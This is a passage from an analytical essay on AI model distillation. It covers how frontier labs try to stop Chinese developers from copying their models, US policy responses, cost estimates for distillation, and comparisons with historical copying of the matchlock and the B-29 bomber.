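A company can also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. Developers have still sometimes recovered hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has responded with further protections. Even when the reasoning stays hidden, a model can learn a good deal from the answers, as the small Qwen student trained with GPT-5.2 did in mathematics.

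Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for ordinary customers. A programmer who wants to know why a model made a mistake can read only the summary.

Refusals can protect a particular skill, but only as well as the least guarded model it can be distilled from. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's staff, they turned to other models.

Refusing more often also means turning away legitimate work. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to design venom-based molecules, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the designs could also have been used to paralyse people. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because it was built to stop novices from making known weapons. The company doubts that any classifier can reliably tell a drug developer from someone with worse intentions in such cases, and wants to reserve the most advanced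 biological help for customers it has vetted.

### Keeping a model from the public

Mythos is the best example of a model that its maker has withheld. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations, then released Fable to everyone. Fable has the same underlying capabilities with more safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By September, Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos. It could have missed one, but a small group of known customers is much easier to watch than the public.

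But withholding Mythos protects Anthropic's lead less than this record suggests. If Fable is essentially the same model with more safeguards, a distiller who gets past Anthropic's other defences can learn nearly as much from Fable as from Mythos, except on the subjects Fable refuses to discuss.

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether they lived in the United States or abroad, and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

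Anthropic understood that the order came from officials' worry about a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic thought had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Although the order was not a response to distillation, it is a useful test of how a total ban would work. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the two models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using them. The ban on foreigners alone was narrower and less expensive, but impossible to enforce at short notice.

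### What Washington has done

American policy on distillation has so far consisted mostly of accusations and plans. Asia Times reports that in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but in it he promised to share information with American companies, develop good practices for defence, and explore ways to hold those responsible to account.

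The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply their accounts. The government would then publish a list of those responsible. Officials would decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could choose to freeze their property. Supporters see this discretion as leverage, because a president can offer not to impose penalties if a company stops. Industry groups worry that screening customers would be a lot of work, especially for cloud providers.

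In late April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese distillation, and sent a formal message to Beijing. A presidential memorandum in June ordered military and intelligence agencies to help protect American models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

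Penalties have been harder to agree on because they affect the rest of the relationship with China. Uren recounts that in mid-June the Commerce Department had been preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions. The administration has been more willing to act on chips, and in November it announced further limits on China's access to them. Anthropic argues that such limits also restrict distillation, because a developer needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. The limits would make it more expensive for a developer to train on a model's answers, but would not stop it from collecting them.

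### What withholding costs the seller

The reported campaigns grew after Anthropic began to publicise them. In February it attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and in July it counted 12.1 million in two weeks. Bans and identity checks had not stopped large-scale access, but the increase does not prove that the defences are getting worse, because better detection may account for some of it.

The stricter measures seem to have worked better, but they also take more away from customers. Anthropic cannot expect to fully protect its best models while selling them to millions of strangers, and it needs those sales. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers it turns away can go to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which is already winning users in the United States, so a policy meant to hold back Chinese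 developers could help them find customers.

If Anthropic alone withholds a model, it alone loses sales, and distillers can still learn from the models its competitors sell. Native buyers in North America benefited from similar competition among gun sellers. A government could require every American company to withhold its best models, which would leave distillers with only weaker models to learn from. But the companies would all lose foreign customers, and the June order suggests that they might lose many domestic ones too.

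How much they would gain in return depends on how badly Chinese developers need American answers. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that losing them would be only a temporary setback. China lacks companies like those that pay programmers and other professionals to write training data for American developers, but such companies are cheap to start and would appear if there were demand. The blog also expected distillation to matter less to developers inside large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. It made that prediction before Anthropic accused Alibaba, one such company, of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had measured. If Anthropic's count is even roughly right, Alibaba went to considerable trouble to get Claude's answers, though it may have been able to manage without them.

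Delay may be a more realistic aim than permanent secrecy. Suppose a company limits a new model to trusted customers for six months before selling it to everyone. Distillers have to start six months later, when the company may already have something better. But the company also gives up six months of public sales of its best product, and a rival may release an equal model in the meantime.

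## Whether distillation lowers the barrier further than copying hardware did

Some hardware is much easier to copy than other hardware. The smiths on Tanegashima needed two guns, about two years and a lesson from a visiting blacksmith to copy the musket. China, despite its vast industrial economy and decades of effort, was still struggling in 2019 to make a dependable engine for its best fighter jets. Distillation could therefore be harder than copying a musket and much easier than copying a jet engine.

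### The Soviet copy of an American bomber

On 29 July 1944, an American B-29 bomber returning from a raid on Manchuria made an emergency landing at Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. Two more landed there within months, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, which had asked for 120 B-29s and received none, sent the crews home but kept the aircraft. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than was spent on the project that built the first atomic bombs.

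In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, kept another for reference and used a third for test flights. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, and 900 factories and research institutes shared the work. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. The Soviet Union eventually built about 850.

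The engineers could measure a part and still not know how to make it from Soviet materials. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses and could not switch to American ones. For each aluminium part, the engineers worked out how strong it had to be, then chose a sheet slightly thicker or thinner than the original. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy. They kept its weight within 1% of the target. They also had to analyse plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that Soviet industry did not make, and to reproduce a system of early computers that aimed the guns by remote control.

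Stalin wanted an exact copy of the B-29, because a change to one part could force changes to others, but he later allowed a few substitutions. The most important was the engine. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had a powerful enough engine of their own. Like the B-29's engine, it tended to catch fire at first.

The Tu-4 shows that a determined state could copy a very complex machine from samples, though few other countries could have done it. Besides the samples, Tupolev's team had help from Soviet intelligence, which already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Tupolev could also call on an entire aircraft industry, whose staff worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under threat from the secret police.

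### Jet engines and the growth of complexity

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have since become much harder to copy. In their account, an imitator has an advantage over the inventor only if it can acquire the necessary skills and equipment fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads.

Both conditions held around 1900. Manufacturers used much the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and an engineer could usually see how a new device worked. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-built, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts.

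Combat aircraft then became far more complicated. Gilli and Gilli write that one had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between parts grows faster than the number of parts. If any two parts could interfere with each other, a machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider:

300 parts: 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs

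300,000 parts: 300,000 × 299,999 / 2 ≈ 45 billion pairs

Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. They also have much less room for error. In a jet engine, a change of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a rotating part and its surroundings can matter. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it easier to detect on radar.

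Even good information may not help a copier who lacks the right equipment. Soviet spies found out how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the remaining know-how is tacit and spread among thousands of engineers and workers, so no single spy or defector could supply it.

Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had worked on this kind of fighter engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

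Gilli and Gilli's argument is about matching the best weapons, but a country can do a good deal of damage with second-best ones. The Tu-4 shows that a high number of parts does not by itself prevent copying. Gilli and Gilli accept that Soviet methods worked in the first half of the twentieth century, but think they had stopped working by the 1970s. Their evidence on precision and tacit knowledge seems stronger than the count of parts, because it explains why money and stolen plans were not enough.

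Distillation avoids much of this difficulty. A frontier model may have trillions of weights, and even its developers cannot explain what most of them do. A distiller doesn't have to reproduce any of them, since training finds different weights that give similar answers. But the distiller still has to build and run its own training system, which takes the sort of experience Gilli and Gilli describe.

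### What imitation usually costs

There are better figures on the cost of imitation for commercial products than for weapons. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, surveyed firms about 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. According to the summary in Mansfield (1984), *R&D and Innovation*, legal imitations cost on average about 65% as much as the originals and took about 70% as long, though the figures varied considerably from product to product.

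The survey's cost figures included research, prototypes, factories, equipment and the expense of starting production and sales. If they had included only the price of a sample, imitation would have looked almost free. Estimates of what distillation costs also depend on which expenses are included.

Innovators kept introducing products even though rivals could copy them for less. Samuelson and Scotchmer explain that reverse engineering is usually expensive or slow, and either can protect the innovator. If a rival needs two years to copy a product, the innovator has two years of sales without that competitor. A rival that has to spend nearly as much as the innovator did cannot easily charge much less.

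Samuelson and Scotchmer give plug-moulding as an example of a method that removes both protections. A boatbuilder buys a competitor's boat, makes a mould from its hull, and uses it to produce identical hulls. Twelve American states banned such copying in the 1970s and 1980s. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's law in 1989, but Congress protected hull designs in 1998. Samuelson and Scotchmer think a temporary restriction can make sense when copying is so cheap and fast that innovators cannot recover their investment. They also note that plug-moulding may not count as reverse engineering, because the copier need not learn anything about boat design.

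Distillation is similar in that respect, but a student model is not identical to its teacher in the way a moulded hull is identical to the original. Stolen weights would be a closer match to the moulded hull.

Distillers still need time. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is very short compared with Mansfield's survey, in which rivals imitated 60% of the patented products within four years. But AI models also go out of date quickly. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a rival seven months behind will always be competing with the previous model. The company keeps its lead among customers who want the best model, though it may have to cut the price of its older ones.

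### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that distillation lowers the barrier further than copying hardware did rests on four premises:

1. Distillation costs a smaller share of what the original cost.
2. More people and organisations have the necessary skill and inputs.
3. The copy performs nearly as well as the original.
4. Further copies are almost free, whereas every gun needs iron, labour and powder.

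All four need to be true of the same copy. If one student model is cheap and a different one is nearly as good as its teacher, this does not show that anyone can make a good copy cheaply.

### The cost of the answers and the cost of the model

The estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, from Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Prices vary between models, so assume a list price of $25 per million tokens:

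150,000 million tokens × $25 = $3.75 million

400,000 million tokens × $25 = $10 million

A 90% discount from a reseller would reduce this to at most $1 million. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens and cost $38 million to $94 million at the list price.

These amounts are small compared with what American developers spend. Wildeford and Bearman cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development between 2024 and early 2026. Ten million dollars is about 0.06% of that. These figures make it plausible that distillers avoid nearly all the cost of the original.

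But the answers are only what the distiller buys from the teacher's owner. It also needs a base model, staff and chips. Suppose a developer wants a model about as large as Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights for each token, and trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

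A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 13 million hours for this, so 10,000 such chips would take nearly two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $26 million.

Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. It also puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. All the amounts in the table are assumptions guided by these findings.

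| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 150–400 billion tokens at $25 per million | $4–10 million |
| Pre-training | 13 million chip-hours at $2 | $26 million |
| Reinforcement learning | As much again | $26 million |
| Experiments | Twice the cost of the two runs together | $104 million |
| Staff | 200 people at $200,000 for a year | $40 million |
| Total | | $200–206 million |

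The answers make up only 2–5% of the total cost. Different prices or a smaller team would change the total, but the answers would remain a small part of it unless the other costs were several times lower.

A fairer comparison is with what the developer would have spent without a teacher. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, so the estimates here assume a threefold or fivefold reduction. If the reduction applies to all the computing in the table, the developer would otherwise have spent about $510 million to $820 million, and the distilled model would cost 24–39% as much. If it applies only to the two training runs and not to the experiments, the developer would otherwise have spent about $300 million to $400 million, and the distilled model would cost 50–67% as much.

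So a realistic share is between a quarter and two-thirds, and the upper end is about the average in the survey of ordinary products. The comparison is not exact, because the survey compared an imitator's spending with the innovator's, while these figures compare two ways for the same developer to build a model. The innovator may have spent far more than either method costs, partly on ideas that did not work.

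For a team that starts with a free open-weight base model, the teacher model's answers are most of the cost, but only because another company has already paid to train the base model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. At $25 per million tokens, that much text would cost $100,000. The chip time to train a model with 32 billion weights on it would cost a few thousand dollars.

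Distillation almost certainly costs a smaller share of the original development cost than copying a bomber or a jet engine did, but there is no good reason to think it costs a smaller share than copying a matchlock did. The Soviet Union spent more on the Tu-4 bomber than on any previous aircraft. Tokitaka paid a very high price for two guns and then had several smiths work for months, which was still a modest expense for a lord. Nobody knows what generations of European gunmakers spent developing the matchlock, so the share he paid can't be calculated.

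### Who has the skill and the chips

Many people can distill a small model. The rubric-based experiment with GPT-5.2 cost about $1,500 in fees, which a university department could afford. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and recruitment notices, so the practice extends well beyond a few famous companies.

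The equipment is also general-purpose. A developer can use the same chips and much of the same software to distil a model, train one from scratch or serve customers. In this respect, AI is more like manufacturing around 1900 than modern jet-engine production, which requires machine tools that no commercial company needs.

Buying answers can make up for a shortage of chips. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because the teacher runs on its owner's chips and the distiller pays only for what it uses. According to Interconnects, getting round a ban on an American model is far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips.

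However, few organisations can make a copy that competes with frontier models. The same names recur in the accusations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September, after Anthropic and the White House had already done so. Large-scale training needs many chips, which are concentrated in a few places. According to a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI, China had 14%, and all other countries combined had 12%.

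In sixteenth-century Japan, ironworkers in many provinces already had most of the skills and tools for making a musket. Making a frontier-level student model requires much scarcer resources, but more organisations can probably do it than could have copied a B-29 in 1945, when even the Soviet Union had to mobilise a whole industry. Far more copiers could make a small student model with a few useful skills, perhaps more than the number of smiths who could make a musket.

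### How good the copy has to be

A copied machine often has to be nearly complete before it is useful. A gun can kill its owner if the breech plug fails, and a bomber with excellent wings cannot take off without working engines.

A student model can be useful long before it matches its teacher. If the teacher solves 80% of a customer's problems and the student solves 60%, the customer may still choose the student because it is cheaper. Where a program can check the answers, the customer can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 94% of the time:

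1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. But some of the models distilled from R1 did much better when they could make many attempts.

A partly successful copy of a model can still be useful, which is not true of most machines, and this supports a version of the premise about performance. A distiller can stop early and still have something to use or sell, whereas Tupolev could not have stopped after copying 80% of a B-29.

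Extra attempts do not help with a task the student model cannot do, such as writing full exploits, which Kimi K3 failed to do in testing. The hardware copies matched their originals more consistently. The Tu-4 could do essentially what the B-29 did, and a good Japanese musket was as deadly as an imported one.

The evidence on cost and performance also comes from different models. R1's students were cheap to make, but they were small models trained by a teacher whose reasoning was visible. K3 comes close to the frontier in general ability, but Moonshot did so much of the work itself that K3 was not a cheap copy, even if Claude's answers helped. No known model has come close to a frontier teacher on a wide range of work while costing as little as a small student. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against distillers, concede that how much capability is transferred is unclear and disputed.

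### The chips needed to run a copy

Once a developer has trained a model, duplicating the file of weights takes hours and costs almost nothing. Gunsmiths and aircraft factories could not duplicate a finished product this way. The Soviet Union needed three large plants to build its 850 Tu-4s, and workers had to make every part of each one.

But the file does nothing until someone runs it on chips. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes. Suppose each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

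1,400 gigabytes / 141 gigabytes ≈ 10 chips

The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so 16 is more realistic. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $480,000. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $32 an hour, or about $770 a day. R1's student with 32 billion weights fits on a single chip, since it takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

The premise that further copies are almost free holds only for the weights, because running the model takes chips. One set of chips can serve many users at once. If 16 chips produce 5,000 tokens a second and each AI agent needs 50, the set could run 100 agents. A million agents working at the same time would then need 10,000 sets, or 160,000 chips, which would cost $4.8 billion before electricity and buildings.

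Chips and electricity limit the use of a distilled model somewhat as powder and lead limited an army of musketeers. The limit is stricter in that very few companies can manufacture advanced chips, while villagers could make saltpetre for gunpowder from waste. It is looser in that users can usually run a better model on the chips they already have, whereas an army that adopted a new rifle had to replace every gun.

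Copies of a model can also spread to people who could not have made one. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If such a model contains skills distilled from Claude or GPT, anyone who downloads it gets those skills without querying either one. A new gunmaking centre, by contrast, needed its own trained smiths.

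This rapid spread depends on the developer publishing the weights, not on distillation itself. A company could publish a model it had trained entirely on its own data, with the same result, or distil a model and keep the weights secret. But several of the companies accused of distillation do publish their weights, so in their case one successful copier removes most of the barrier for everyone else with enough chips.

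### The three copies side by side

The costs in the last column are the estimates worked out above.

| | Matchlock in Japan | Tu-4 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the original | Two guns, bought outright | Four interned B-29s, one of them wrecked | Answers the distiller can keep, from a model it never holds |
| Prior skill | Forging, metalwork and woodwork | A large aircraft industry with experience of American engines | Experience of training models, which varies with the size of the student |
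| Missing inputs | A way to thread the breech; saltpetre | Unfamiliar materials and electronics | A base model, chips, training methods and hidden reasoning |
| Cost of the first copy | A very high price for the guns, plus months of smiths' work | More than any earlier Soviet aircraft | About $100,000 for a small student on a free base model, or $200 million for a large one |
| Completeness | Full, once a smith had learned to close the breech | Nearly full, with a Soviet engine and guns | Close to the teacher on some tasks and far behind on others |
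| Cost of further copies | Iron and skilled labour for every gun | A factory-built aircraft every time | Almost nothing for the weights, but 1 to 16 chips or more to run them |
| Later dependence | None for making guns | Little, as Soviet designers went on to larger bombers | Fresh answers from each new teacher, unless the developer can train without them |

Distilling a model is clearly cheaper than copying a bomber was for the Tu-4, both for the first copy and for later ones. Compared with the matchlock, distillation's clearest advantage is the lower cost of later copies. The hardware copiers made more complete copies and became more independent afterward.

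### If both copiers lost access to the original

Suppose that no foreign ship reaches Tanegashima after Yaita has learned to close the breech, and that nobody on the island has kept an imported gun. Yaita can go on making muskets because he now knows how to make the whole gun. He can measure one of his own, train apprentices and try a longer barrel or a different spring.

The Soviet Union was in much the same position after 1944, because it never received another B-29. Tupolev's bureau nevertheless developed the Tu-4 into the Tu-85, a much heavier bomber with nearly twice the range, which flew in January 1951. The government cancelled it in favour of a newer Soviet design.

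If American companies blocked every distiller completely, existing student models would not get worse. Their developers would still have the weights, the saved answers and the chips. They could train a larger base model on the old answers, and that student might well do better than the first. They could also add recent facts through further pre-training. But they could no longer ask the teacher model about new problems or have it grade the student's latest attempts.

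The loss becomes more serious when an American company releases a much better model. A small team that has only fine-tuned open-weight models on other people's answers cannot reproduce the improvement. It has to wait until someone publishes a better model.

Without a teacher model, a company like Moonshot could still respond, but more slowly. Suppose distillation had cut its need for computing power to a third, and its supply of computing power triples every year. Losing the teacher would then delay it by a year. If distillation had saved it five times as much computing power as it used, the delay would be about a year and a half. The delay would not grow over time, provided the company's computing power kept increasing as fast as its rivals'.

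The company would also still know what the new model could do, and that knowledge is useful in itself. Epoch AI points out that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. It also describes a small team of academics who, with limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. None of these efforts required the access that distillation does, though the researchers had strong skills.

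Unlike a gun, a distilled model can help its developer build the next one, by writing code, producing training data and grading the new model's attempts. Wildeford and Bearman worry that distillation therefore improves a country's starting point for the next generation of AI as well as its current models. This benefit would continue after the cut-off, but the American companies would have better models to help with their research and more chips to run them on, so the gap could still widen.

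How well a distiller copes with losing access to the teacher model will depend largely on how much its staff learned beforehand. Tupolev's engineers had to learn how to make each of the B-29's parts, and thousands of factory workers also learned new skills they could use on later aircraft. A distiller can teach its model a skill such as operating a web browser by training it on another model's successful attempts, without building the practice websites and automatic checks that reinforcement learning would need. This saves money while the teacher is available. After the cut-off, the company would have to build those websites and checks and learn to use them before it could improve the skill by itself.
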